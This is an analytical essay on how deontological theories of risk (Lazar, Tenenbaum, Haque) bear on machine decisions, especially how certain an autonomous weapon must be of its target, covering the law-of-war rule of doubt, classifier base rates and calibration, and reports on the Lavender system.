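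He keeps two theses. The first, Ranking, is that the reasons for and against an act are comparable enough to combine, at least along any one dimension of moral importance. The reasons needn't have exact weights, and one may cancel or amplify another. Ranking rules out incomparable reasons, meaning pairs where neither outweighs the other and the two aren't even roughly equal.

His argument against incomparability uses a national park. Suppose the only way to stop a parliament from allowing mining there is to set off a bomb that will certainly kill an innocent person. If natural beauty and innocent life are incomparable, nobody can say which matters more here, which is already hard to believe. If the bomb is instead very unlikely to kill anyone, surely saving the park can outweigh the risk. But if it outweighs a 1 per cent risk, we can raise the risk to 2 per cent, 3 per cent and so on until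 the two sides are roughly equal, which means they were comparable all along. Anyone who believes in incomparability must therefore extend it to every risk, however small. Since almost any choice might involve some incomparable consideration, the result is total paralysis.

Someone who believes in incomparability can object that, as the risk rises, the comparison might enter a range where it has no answer, without ever reaching rough equality. This objection doesn't help a designer much, because a machine still has to do something in that range.

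The second thesis, Linear Discounting, holds that a reason counts in direct proportion to its probability. It is surprisingly hard to justify. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne asked what could make an extra 0.01 of probability matter more when added to 0.1 than when added to 0.9. Lazar dismisses this as "table-thumping". One of his own arguments for the thesis is the partition problem that the commanders Boris and Doris faced.

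He also argues for adjusting utilities rather than probabilities. Probabilities represent what the evidence supports, so only a consideration about evidence could justify treating them differently.

### The break-even probability

Agent-relative reasons enter this theory as extra weight. The surgeon lost a fixed 10 points for killing, but a designer can just as easily multiply the harm. Suppose a machine gains B by acting if its belief is true and does harm H if its belief is false. Harm that it does itself counts k times as much as harm that it fails to prevent. The standard design's rule for the drug and the weapon then applies with kH in place of the plain harm. If the belief is true with probability p, the machine should act only when

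p > kH / (kH + B)

When kH is 10 and B is 1, the weapon may fire only if the probability that its target is a combatant is above 10/11, or 0.91. When B is 5, the threshold is 10/15, or 0.67. Without the multiplier, and with H at 1, these thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.17. The multiplier therefore avoids the monstrous conclusion that a weapon should fire at anyone more likely than not to be a combatant.

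It doesn't remove every such verdict. When B is 100, the break-even point drops to 0.09, so by the formula the weapon should fire at someone who is 90 per cent likely to be a civilian. A designer can also use the formula to work out k from a threshold. If B and H are equal, requiring 95 per cent certainty sets k at 19, and requiring 99 per cent sets it at 99. Anyone who picks a threshold for a given strike has therefore in effect picked a value of k. The advantage of stating k is that it also determines how the threshold should change with the stakes.

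A weight k large enough to imitate an absolute constraint makes small risks count for far too much. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, gives an example. Suppose a violation counts as worse than the loss of a million lives, so that saving a million people can't justify one. Someone can save ten thousand people by an act that is probably fine, but a few morally sensitive people believe that a constraint forbids it, and this leaves a 1 per cent chance that they are right. One per cent of more than a million is more than ten thousand, so the person must let the ten thousand die. Pruss finds this very implausible. His case involves doubt about morality itself, but the arithmetic is the same when the doubt is about whether a target is a civilian.

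### Riskier killings

The formula assumes that a wrongful killing does the same harm whatever the killer believed. Lazar (2017) denies this in *Risky Killing*. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside through no fault of his own. In one version, there were no signs of life and the probability that somebody was inside was 0.01. In another, she heard a voice that might have been a television, and the probability was 0.8. Lazar claims that the second killing is objectively worse, even in light of all the facts. This goes further than saying, as most people would, that Allie is more to blame in the second version, or that only then was her choice wrong given her beliefs.

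One of his arguments is about disrespect. If Allie goes ahead at a risk of 0.8, she treats avoiding an innocent death as worth at most 1.25 times the commercial gain from the demolition. At 0.01, she treats it as worth at most 100 times the gain, which may still be disrespectful but is much less so. The other argument is about security, which means being safe from wrongful harm without relying on luck. If Allie goes ahead at 0.8, she shows that she would do the same at any lower risk, so Bruce's survival depends much more on luck.

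Lazar argues that all this concerns the killing itself and not only Allie's blameworthiness, since one can change without the other. If somebody secretly drugs Allie and the drug makes her reckless, she is probably blameless, but what she does to Bruce is just as disrespectful. Lazar has less to say to those who, like Derek Parfit, think that risk makes no difference to a deliberate murder. He imagines a revolver with 1,000 chambers and says that the shooter surely wrongs the victim more with 999 bullets in it than with one. He offers little further argument to readers who don't share that intuition, although he suggests that the malice of the act may be obscuring it.

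Lazar extends the principle to doubts about whether a target is innocent, the kind of doubt that arises for an autonomous weapon. In his illustration, killing an innocent person counts as −100 if the killer was certain the victim was innocent and −50 if certain the victim was guilty, and the value changes linearly between the two. Killing someone who is 50 per cent likely to be innocent then has an expected value of 0.5 × −75 = −37.5. If every wrongful killing counted as −100, the expected value would be −50. An objective worth 40 would therefore justify the killing on the first calculation but not on the second.

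This makes the principle look lenient, but that depends on the comparison. Scaling Lazar's numbers down by ten gives these break-even probabilities for the two strikes:

| Harm of a wrongful killing | B = 1 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Rises from 5 to 10 with the probability of innocence | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Always 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

A designer who started from the top row would relax the weapon's threshold by adopting the principle, and one who started from the bottom row would tighten it. (Lazar actually thinks that the wrong grows faster and faster as innocence becomes more likely, a view he defends in *In Dubious Battle*, a paper on killing in war.)

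The principle also helps with the thousand decisions that each carry a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person. If we simply add up the expected deaths, these decisions are equivalent to knowingly killing ten innocent people. On Lazar's scale, they come to 1,000 × 0.01 × 50.5 = 505, about half the total of 1,000 for the ten known killings. That seems closer to what most people think, and it doesn't require distorting the probabilities.

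It is unclear how much of this applies to machines. For Lazar, the probabilities that matter are the agent's own sincere and sane ones, because only those reveal the agent's attitude, and a targeting program may have no attitude to reveal. The argument from security seems easier to apply, since a firing threshold written in software fixes exactly which risks the weapon will run, and a laxer threshold makes the people exposed to it less secure.

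### Permission to do less than the best

Lazar argued in *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017) that a theory has to change its rule for choosing, not just its utilities, to leave people free to do less than the best.

Three trolley cases show why. In the first, you can save ten people only by diverting a trolley towards two others, and Lazar thinks this is permissible. In the second, one trolley threatens ten strangers and another threatens your son. You can stop only one, and it is permissible to save your son. In the third, you can save your son only by diverting a trolley towards two people, and this is impermissible. These verdicts are inconsistent on a single scale. If saving ten outweighs not killing two, and saving your son outweighs saving ten, then saving your son should outweigh not killing two.

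Lazar's solution is to distinguish a reason's justifying strength, which is its power to make an act permissible, from its requiring strength, which is its power to make it wrong not to act. For example, saving ten people can justify killing two. But you don't have to let your son die to save ten people, while you do have to let him die if you could save him only by killing two.

Under his first rule, COST, you may do an act if no alternative has a higher expected value, counting agent-relative reasons. You may also do it if every better alternative either would require an unreasonably large sacrifice from you for the extra good it does, or is better only because it benefits you.

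Suppose you can run into a burning house with a 0.5 chance of saving a stranger and a 0.3 chance of dying. If both lives count equally, going in saves an expected 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 lives on balance, so a maximiser has to go in. COST lets you stay outside if a 0.3 chance of death is an unreasonable sacrifice. It also lets you give up more than the other person gains. Lazar's *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* describes a thirsty walker in the desert who gives the last of the water to a companion who needs it less. A maximiser would have to drink it, but COST permits the gift because drinking the water is better only for the walker.

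Much depends here on the word "unreasonable", which Lazar doesn't quantify. His second rule, RJ, is more general and leaves even more unspecified. It permits an act if no requiring reasons count against it, or if the requiring reasons against it weigh less than all the justifying and requiring reasons for it, with each reason weighted by its probability.

The two rules can give different verdicts in the first trolley case. If diverting the trolley has the higher expected value and requires no sacrifice from you, COST requires you to kill the two people. RJ can allow you to leave the trolley alone, because saving ten may justify the killing without requiring it. Lazar and Graham (2021) argue in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* that lesser evils are often permissible but not required, and that this raises new problems for a deontological decision theory.

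### A chooser with no interests of its own

If nothing can be good or bad for the machine making the choice, neither of COST's exceptions can apply. An act is then permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value, so COST becomes a maximising rule with extra weight on doing harm. This is an inference from COST's wording that Lazar doesn't make about machines.

COST has the uncomfortable consequence that the weapon must fire whenever the probability that the target is a combatant is above break-even, a threshold that was supposed to limit when it may fire. With kH at 10 and B at 1, firing at a target who is 92 per cent likely to be a combatant scores 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12, while holding fire scores 0. RJ avoids this consequence if the good that a strike does can justify killing without requiring it. That seems a strong reason for a weapon's designer to prefer RJ, despite its vagueness.

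The alternative is to pass COST's permission to the people the machine serves, and Lazar's reasons for the permission suggest that those people should have it. In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, Lazar argues that someone who always had to accept a loss so that another person could gain slightly more would be a mere site for producing value, whereas people matter unconditionally. In *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options* (2020), Lazar adds that people own their interests and are entitled to a say over how those interests count. Both reasons apply to a passenger or a patient, but neither applies to a car or a drug pump unless the machine has moral status of its own.

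If the permission does pass to machines, it changes in two ways. First, a rescue robot's owner can't refuse to send it into a burning house on the ground that someone might die, because the owner stands to lose only a robot, which is a much more reasonable sacrifice for a 0.5 chance of saving a life. Second, the machine can't be generous without permission. The walker may give away the water because it belongs to the walker, but a car that accepted a large risk to its passenger to spare a stranger a smaller one would be giving up the passenger's safety, and the passenger would have to agree first.

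### Should duties be multiplied at all?

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplying values by probabilities. He thinks it makes sense for people who want as much of something as possible, such as investors seeking the highest return, but people with a duty not to lie aren't trying to maximise anything. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it's far from obvious that taking a 10 per cent risk of lying is a tenth as disrespectful as lying.

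Tenenbaum agrees that risk matters. In his example, a driver taking food to people in a famine may not cut across farmland where children often run about unseen, but must do so at harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away. He says the two drives are different kinds of act, because the first endangers children and the second imposes only a trivial risk. Rules of duty apply to kinds of act, such as killing and endangering. Probability isn't the only thing that distinguishes these kinds. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that his driving might be more likely to kill a passenger than a few shots fired at the same person from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering.

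Tenenbaum uses two cases to argue against any break-even point. In one, you can shoot an attacker, but a bystander is running towards the line of fire and you would probably hit her. If that makes the shot wrong, aiming a millimetre to one side, which lowers the risk very slightly, surely doesn't make it right. But if there is a break-even point, then somewhere a change that small does turn a wrong shot into a right one. The objection is fair, but enough millimetres add up to a safe shot, so Tenenbaum has to say that the boundary is vague, and he admits that such boundaries are notoriously difficult to make sense of. A program still needs a definite answer for cases in the vague region.

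In the other case, three people are drowning in each of two bays and your boat can reach only one bay. Your chance of arriving in time is 0.98 on the right and 0.97 on the left. Tenenbaum thinks you may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance. COST forbids this, since going right is better and requires no sacrifice from you. He adds that the permission doesn't seem to depend on whether there are three people in each bay or twenty. But tossing the coin gives up only 0.015 expected lives with three people in each bay and 50 with 10,000, and fairness seems a much weaker excuse for losing 50. A designer could handle this by giving fairness a modest weight of its own.

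Tenenbaum's positive view relies on the claim that people can usually do something intentionally only if they know they can do it, so ignorance changes which acts are available to them. If you have forgotten what you promised your wife, you can't intentionally keep the promise, and you needn't buy yogurt merely because that is what you most likely promised. If your guest might be vegetarian, you have to find out before you cook. The view therefore gives deontologists a duty to investigate, which Holly Smith doubted they could have. That duty would stop a weapon from leaving a sensor off to avoid triggering a prohibition.

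*Duty and knowledge* (Isaacs 2014) proposes a related approach, in which duties themselves refer to what the agent knows. Tenenbaum has more sympathy for this than for multiplication but thinks it puts knowledge in the wrong place. If you had to serve a vegetarian meal only when you knew that your guest was vegetarian, a host who loves meat could avoid the duty by not phoning to ask. Lazar notes that even Isaacs doesn't endorse the proposal. Lazar grants that juries manage with belief beyond reasonable doubt, but he thinks it's at least defensible to rely on probability, the guide that everyone else uses.

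Requiring knowledge solves the skier problem. If the rifleman knows that each skier is a murderer, he may shoot each of them, and there are no probabilities to combine. But what counts as knowledge seems to depend on the stakes. In another of Tenenbaum's cases, you charge children to pet your llama, Larry, and you know that Larry doesn't spit. Then you learn that the next child, Laura, is so allergic to llama saliva that contact would leave her in agony for life. You now shouldn't let her near Larry, even though your evidence about him hasn't changed. Tenenbaum replies that you no longer know that Larry won't spit.

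Someone building a machine would still need most of what this reply was supposed to replace. If knowing requires more confidence when the possible harm is greater, the designer has to decide how much more, and kH / (kH + B) is one answer. Tenenbaum objects that a mathematical function wouldn't explain why the correct verdicts about duty are correct, though he doesn't deny that one could match them all. That explanation matters a great deal to philosophers, but a weapon that held fire in all the right cases would be a success without it.

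Tenenbaum's cases of repeated risk are harder to dismiss. Suppose you sometimes bring your dog to a large office where one unknown colleague has a dangerous allergy to dogs. The dog could harm this person only if the three of you got stuck in a lift together, so the occasional ride is fine. Then you become the lift operator. Each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day now carries a significant risk, and Tenenbaum thinks you should leave it at home. Weighing duties by probability can't justify both verdicts if each ride brings the same benefit, because a thousand rides multiply the expected harm and the expected benefit equally. Machines are nearly always in the lift operator's position, since their designers settle thousands of future decisions at once, and this is a reason to assess the whole policy as well as each act.

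Adding up small risks does give the right answer in another of his cases, where driving to the shop for running shoes will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one of the world's seven billion people. Nobody faces more than a one-in-seven-billion risk, so a theory based only on each individual's rights would allow the trip. Adding up the risks gives one expected death, so this method forbids it.

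### Lives against headaches

Many deontologists think we should save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches. They usually accept limited aggregation, the view that enough lost legs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. According to Alex Voorhoeve, a harm to you counts against a stranger's life only if you would have no duty to bear that harm to save the stranger. You would have a duty to put up with a headache but not to give up your legs, so only the loss of your legs counts.

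Multiplying by probabilities breaks the rule that headaches count for nothing when a life is at stake. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* describes a choice between treating Xavier, who has a 99 per cent chance of a fatal illness, and treating a billion people who have a 10 per cent chance of all getting a headache. Saving Xavier's life is worth 1,000,000, and curing a headache is worth 1, or nothing if Xavier's life is at stake. Treating Xavier has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. But there is a 0.001 chance that Xavier is fine and the others are ill, in which case the headaches do count, so treating them has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000. Maximising expected value therefore means treating the headaches, even though Xavier will almost certainly die.

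Lazar considers two repairs that fail. The first compares the risk that each person faces beforehand. If Xavier has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and each of 50 million others has a 1 in 10 million chance, each of the others would have a duty to accept that small risk for Xavier's sake. Under this rule, Xavier should therefore be saved, even though five of the others would be expected to die. The second repair compares the harms that people would actually suffer, discounted by their probability. It gives the right answer in Xavier's case, but it forbids any policy that will eventually kill someone for the sake of trivial benefits, such as letting people drive to the shop for popcorn.

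Lazar favours a hybrid view that compares each person's own risk with the total expected harm to the people on the other side. Nobody could have a duty to accept a 99 per cent chance of death to spare strangers their headaches, so Xavier has a claim to help that no number of headaches can outweigh. But someone could have a duty to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death to spare enough people a headache. This is roughly why doctors may recommend painkillers with rare but serious side effects.

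In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) argues that these two attitudes are inconsistent, because if we keep running the tiny risk, somebody will probably die to relieve other people's headaches. With 100,000 people each facing an independent 1 in 100,000 risk, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent. The hybrid's defenders have to accept that death because no single person faced a large risk, while refusing to let Xavier die to relieve the same headaches. For a medical system, this makes the right choice depend on how good its tests are. If a better test could identify the one patient in 100,000 whom the painkiller will kill, that patient would gain the same kind of claim as Xavier.

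## How sure a weapon must be of its target

A designer who accepts the break-even formula can calculate how sure a weapon must be before it fires, once someone has set the weights. Soldiers already have a rule for doubtful targets, which most states accepted by joining a 1977 treaty, but that rule sets no numerical threshold.

### The rule of doubt

Under the law of war, soldiers may attack enemy combatants, but they may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers cases where a soldier can't tell whether someone is a combatant or a civilian. If there is doubt, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian".

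Taken literally, this rule would forbid shooting at anyone if the slightest doubt remained about them. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because armies have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. The delegates who drafted the article did not settle how much doubt is too much. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed protecting a person whose status was in doubt until there were reasonable grounds to suppose he was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected the amendment and adopted no other test.

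Governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have since given their own readings.

| Source | How much doubt protects a person |
|---|---|
| UK military manual | Only "substantial doubt", and the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops |
| Norwegian military manual | It depends on the consequences of not attacking |
| ICRC guidance (2009) | It depends on the certainty reasonably achievable, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do |
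| US manual before 2023 | There is no presumption of civilian status, but a merely speculative case for attacking isn't enough |
| US manual since the 2023 revision | Commanders must presume protection unless the available information indicates a lawful target |

The United States never ratified the protocol, but it treats the distinction between civilians and combatants as binding (*Who Counts as a Combatant*, 2025). Pentagon lawyers used to argue that a presumption of civilian status would demand more certainty than combat allows, and they feared it would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. In *Misdirected*, Haque (2017) called the approach to doubt in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual unreasonable and dangerous. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Its General Counsel, Caroline Krass, described the presumption as a legal duty in *Department of Defense Issues Update to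 DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), but added that commanders could still make timely decisions based on good-faith assessments.

Nasu and Watts (2023), in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, think the revised manual goes further than the treaty. The treaty's rule applies only once a soldier has some doubt, whereas the manual seems to presume from the start that everyone is a civilian. They worry that soldiers will hesitate when they shouldn't. That worry has some force for soldiers under fire, but the American rule is much better for a machine because it makes holding fire the default unless evidence overturns it. The treaty's rule would depend on the machine detecting its own uncertainty, and a bad classifier often assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

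Either version also depends on people to enforce it. In *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses the Defense Department under Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening such protections by removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

### Why the law has no number

Lawyers mostly defend the lack of a numerical threshold by arguing that the right level of certainty depends on the circumstances. A commander who has watched a house for three weeks can reasonably wait for more evidence, but a soldier under fire can't. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* describes a sliding scale on which the standard may come close to certainty when there is plenty of time and intelligence. The US and Israeli militaries have both called their standard "reasonable certainty",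 a phrase that can cover nearly the whole scale. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, but as a matter of policy rather than law.

The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has proposed more definite standards, borrowed from the American law of searches. As Schmitt and Schauss describe his proposal, reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and military equipment. Attacking an object that civilians normally use would require probable cause, and attacking a civilian thought to be fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the person is more likely than not to be fighting. Unconventional targets far from active fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof. Schmitt and Schauss themselves write the relevant factors as formulae, but they leave it to the "reasonable" commander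 to decide where on the scale an attack becomes lawful.

An autonomous weapon's program compares a classifier's score with a cut-off instead of exercising a reasonable commander's judgment. The cut-off sets how certain the weapon must be of its target, whether or not anyone chose it with care. It can vary with the circumstances, but then somebody has to write down how.

The ICRC's wording could also reward bad engineering. If the standard reflects the certainty that a soldier can reasonably achieve, a weapon with a poor camera might seem to deserve a laxer standard because it can't achieve much certainty. But the weapon's maker chose the camera and the commander chose to send that weapon, whereas a soldier in an ambush didn't choose the bad light. It makes more sense to ask what certainty the maker and commander could have achieved with better equipment or by sending a person.

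### Haque's floor and Lazar's objection

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, agrees that the required certainty should vary but thinks there must be a limit below which it can't fall. He argues against what he calls the Balancing Approach, which sets the required certainty only by weighing military against humanitarian considerations. If the military gain is large enough, this approach permits soldiers to intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians. The break-even formula also permitted this when the good at stake was 100 and the required probability fell to 0.09.

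Under Haque's own standard, a soldier may never intentionally kill someone without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and must be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming any belief at all rather than suspending judgement. Above this minimum, the required certainty depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, with extra weight for the difference between killing someone and letting someone die. Except in rare cases, a planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

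The requirement about the weight of the evidence is especially useful for machines. A classifier might give a score of 0.9 both to a figure visible for half a second through smoke and to one that three sensors had tracked for an hour. The first score could easily drop after one more look, but a weapon that checks only the score will treat the two alike. To follow Haque, its designer would have to add a separate test, such as a minimum observation time or agreement among several sensors.

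*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. This objection has some force for weapon designers, since it's unclear what it would take for a targeting program to believe anything. But a preponderance can be as little as 51 per cent. The reply also rejects, as a kind of double-counting, the extra weight Haque gives to killing above the floor, which is one of the main things that would stop a weapon from firing at 51 per cent.

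*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) considers a fixed threshold, equivalent to the criminal courts' standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and concludes that it faces "insurmountable obstacles". Besides leading to paradoxes when risks are combined, a fixed threshold ignores the stakes. A weapon that must be 95 per cent sure may kill a sleeping man who is 96 per cent likely to be an army cook, but may not stop a man who is 94 per cent likely to be about to fire into a crowd. A court can apply one standard to every defendant because it can usually take its time and nobody will die that day if it acquits. On a battlefield, a weapon may have to decide within seconds, and people may die if it holds fire.

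This is a much stronger objection to a single fixed threshold than to Haque's scale, which also responds to the stakes. Haque still disagrees with a weighted calculation because his scale has a floor, a minimum level of certainty required however high the stakes. Suppose a man is 40 per cent likely to be a bomber who will kill 100 people, and a wrongful killing by the weapon counts as 10 deaths. On a weighted calculation, firing prevents an expected 0.4 × 100 = 40 deaths and does expected harm equal to 0.6 × 10 = 6 deaths, so the weapon should fire. Haque's floor forbids it because the man is probably a civilian.

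Many people will agree with the calculation in this case, and 40 expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of a floor. But a floor has a practical use even for those who doubt the philosophy behind it. The figure of 100 is somebody's estimate, and commanders are under pressure to think their targets important. Without a floor, every exaggeration lowers the certainty that the weapon needs, with no limit on how far it can fall. A floor therefore limits the damage a bad estimate of the stakes can do. Someone who finds the expected deaths too many could have the weapon refer such cases to a person.

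### Classifier accuracy and base rates

All these standards concern the probability that a particular person is a combatant, but manufacturers usually report a classifier's sensitivity and specificity instead. Sensitivity is the share of combatants it flags, and specificity is the share of civilians it does not flag.

Suppose a weapon's classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians, and the weapon scans a town of 10,000 people, 500 of whom are combatants. It flags 475 of the combatants. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,500 civilians, which is another 475 people. Half of the people it flags are civilians, even though it classifies 95 per cent of the town correctly.

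The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of combatants among the people whom the weapon scans.

| Combatants in the population | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a combatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

In general, if π is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the probability that a flagged person is a combatant is

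sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

All four rows use the same classifier. If a weapon that was 95 per cent reliable against an armoured column were used in a city where one person in a hundred is a fighter, five out of six people it identified as fighters would not be fighters.

Odds are often easier to work with. With these figures, the classifier is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely to flag a combatant as to flag a civilian, so a flag multiplies the odds that the target is a combatant by 19. Odds of 1 to 19 (a 5 per cent chance) become even. To reach 95 per cent, a flag would have to multiply them by 361. At the same sensitivity, the classifier could flag only about one civilian in 380, instead of one in 20.

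A second check can also raise the chance that a flagged target is real. If another sensor is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, a second flag multiplies the odds by 19 again, and the chance rises from 50 to 95 per cent. But if two cameras both mistake a spade for a rifle, the second adds almost no evidence. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a drone that normally combines its own image recognition with a human operator's judgement and outside intelligence to identify targets. If the enemy knocks out its communications, its own camera may not provide enough justification for a strike, and the drone may have to withdraw.

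Another problem is that the classifier is supposed to detect combatants, but "combatant" is a legal category, and much of what puts someone in it can't be seen. Someone digging a hole beside a road may be planting a bomb or mending a drain. Devitt points out that aid from Médecins Sans Frontières doesn't show that someone is a civilian, because the organisation treats fighters too. Lawyers also disagree about who belongs in the category. The United States regards any member of an organised armed group as a lawful target, while the ICRC counts only those with a continuous combat role. A group's accountant would be a correct hit under the first definition and a false alarm under the second, so a claim of 95 per cent accuracy means little until the maker says which definition the people labelling the test data used.

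### When a weapon's confidence stops being accurate

Many classifiers give a probability, not just a yes or no. If a classifier of combatants is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the people it scores at 0.9 are combatants. Engineers can check this by sorting a large set of known cases by score and counting the share at each score who were combatants. They can often correct a consistently overconfident system by lowering its scores.

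The check covers only conditions like those in the test. Suppose engineers calibrate the classifier above on data in which half the people are combatants. When it flags someone, it correctly reports 95 per cent. The army then uses it in the town where 5 per cent are combatants. It still reports 95 per cent but is right only half the time. A weapon with a strict 95 per cent threshold would kill as many civilians as combatants, and its scores would not reveal the problem.

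The operators could correct for this with the formula if they knew the new base rate, but in a war they seldom do, and it can change within hours. The share of fighters among the people in a district rises when civilians flee and falls when they come back to look for food.

Changes in how people look or behave are harder to correct for. If the fighters take off their uniforms and frightened civilians start carrying guns, sensitivity might fall to 60 per cent, while the share of civilians wrongly flagged might double to 10 per cent. In the same town the weapon would then flag 300 combatants and 950 civilians, so only 24 per cent of those flagged would be combatants. Adjusting the base rate cannot fix this, because the evidence has become weaker. Engineers would need new labelled data from that battlefield, and to label it they would have to find out who each person really was.

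The enemy will also try to cause such errors. In one of Devitt's examples, an adversary feeds a tank crew false data showing civilians in front of a building, and by chance there really are civilians there. The crew's belief is true, and the feed has been reliable before, but the crew would have believed the same thing had the street been empty. Devitt explains the problem using the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of tracking, which requires a belief to change when the facts change. Engineers could test a weapon for this by changing only the fact that matters in a scene, such as whether the object in someone's hands is a rifle, and checking whether the weapon's score changes. If the score stays high either way, it is very weak evidence about the target.

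Once the weapon is in use, its errors may never be discovered. If the army counts every dead man as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, the weapon will look highly accurate. Human intelligence analysis has similar weaknesses. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* warns that commanders who rely too heavily on vague or incorrect analysis can become wrongly confident in a target's identification.

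### Lavender

The best-documented case of AI in choosing human targets involves a system that recommends targets for people to approve, rather than an autonomous weapon. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

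According to these officers, Lavender at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. This seems to be the relevant measure of accuracy, since it covers the people the system marked rather than the whole population. If the rate held for the full list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. The officers said the mistakes included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

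Two of the officers also said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed each strike to make sure the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

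The anonymous officers and the military disagree partly about what to call the software, but it matters more that they contradict each other about what the analysts did with it. If the analysts investigated each person properly, the 10 per cent error rate applies to an early stage, and the final rate was lower. If they took 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, the final rate was probably close to 10 per cent, because that check can't separate a militant from a civilian man and so adds hardly any evidence.

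The reported limits on civilian deaths also show how little certainty about the target may protect civilians by itself. If a target is 90 per cent likely to be a junior militant and the strike is expected to kill 15 bystanders, which was reportedly the limit and not the average, the expected number of civilian deaths is 15.1. The extra 0.1 comes from the chance that the target is a civilian. Raising the certainty to 99 per cent reduces the total only to 15.01. Greater certainty would still make it less likely that the bystanders died in a strike on the wrong person, but a state that wanted to save civilians would save far more by lowering the limit than by improving the classifier.

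There is much less evidence about weapons that select and attack people by themselves. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reported in November 2026 that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in use in Gaza and Ukraine. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published the same month, Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn pointed to growing reports that armed forces were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people take part in a given attack. Without knowing that, nobody can calculate an error rate for the machines alone.

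### Arkin's argument that a machine can wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed a software check on lethal force called the ethical governor, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. One of his main reasons is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether a man is reaching for a gun or a phone may be killed, but a robot can wait even if that means being destroyed.

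The argument fits well with the standards above. The British read the rule of doubt as giving way to the safety of troops, but a robot working alone has no troops to protect. The break-even formula also sets a higher threshold for a robot. Suppose a wrongful killing counts as a loss of 10, while shooting a real attacker saves the soldier's life, worth 1, and brings a further military gain of 0.2. The soldier needs to be 10 / 11.2, or 89 per cent, sure. With a robot in the soldier's place, only the gain of 0.2 remains, and the threshold rises to 10 / 10.2, or 98 per cent.

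Under Haque's rules on precautions, soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty. They must then take further precautions, unless these would add substantially more risk to the soldiers than they would remove from civilians. That exception can't apply when no soldier is nearby, so under these rules, too, an unaccompanied robot should nearly always check its target again.

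Checking a target again before firing is often much better than firing at once. If a wrongful killing counts as −10 and a rightful one as +1, firing at a target who is 92 per cent likely to be a combatant has an expected score of 0.92 − 0.08 × 10, or 0.12. If the weapon instead waits for a second, independent check with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity, and fires only if the check confirms the target, the expected score is 0.92 × 0.95 − 0.08 × 0.05 × 10, or about 0.83, provided the opportunity lasts. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above about 86 per cent.

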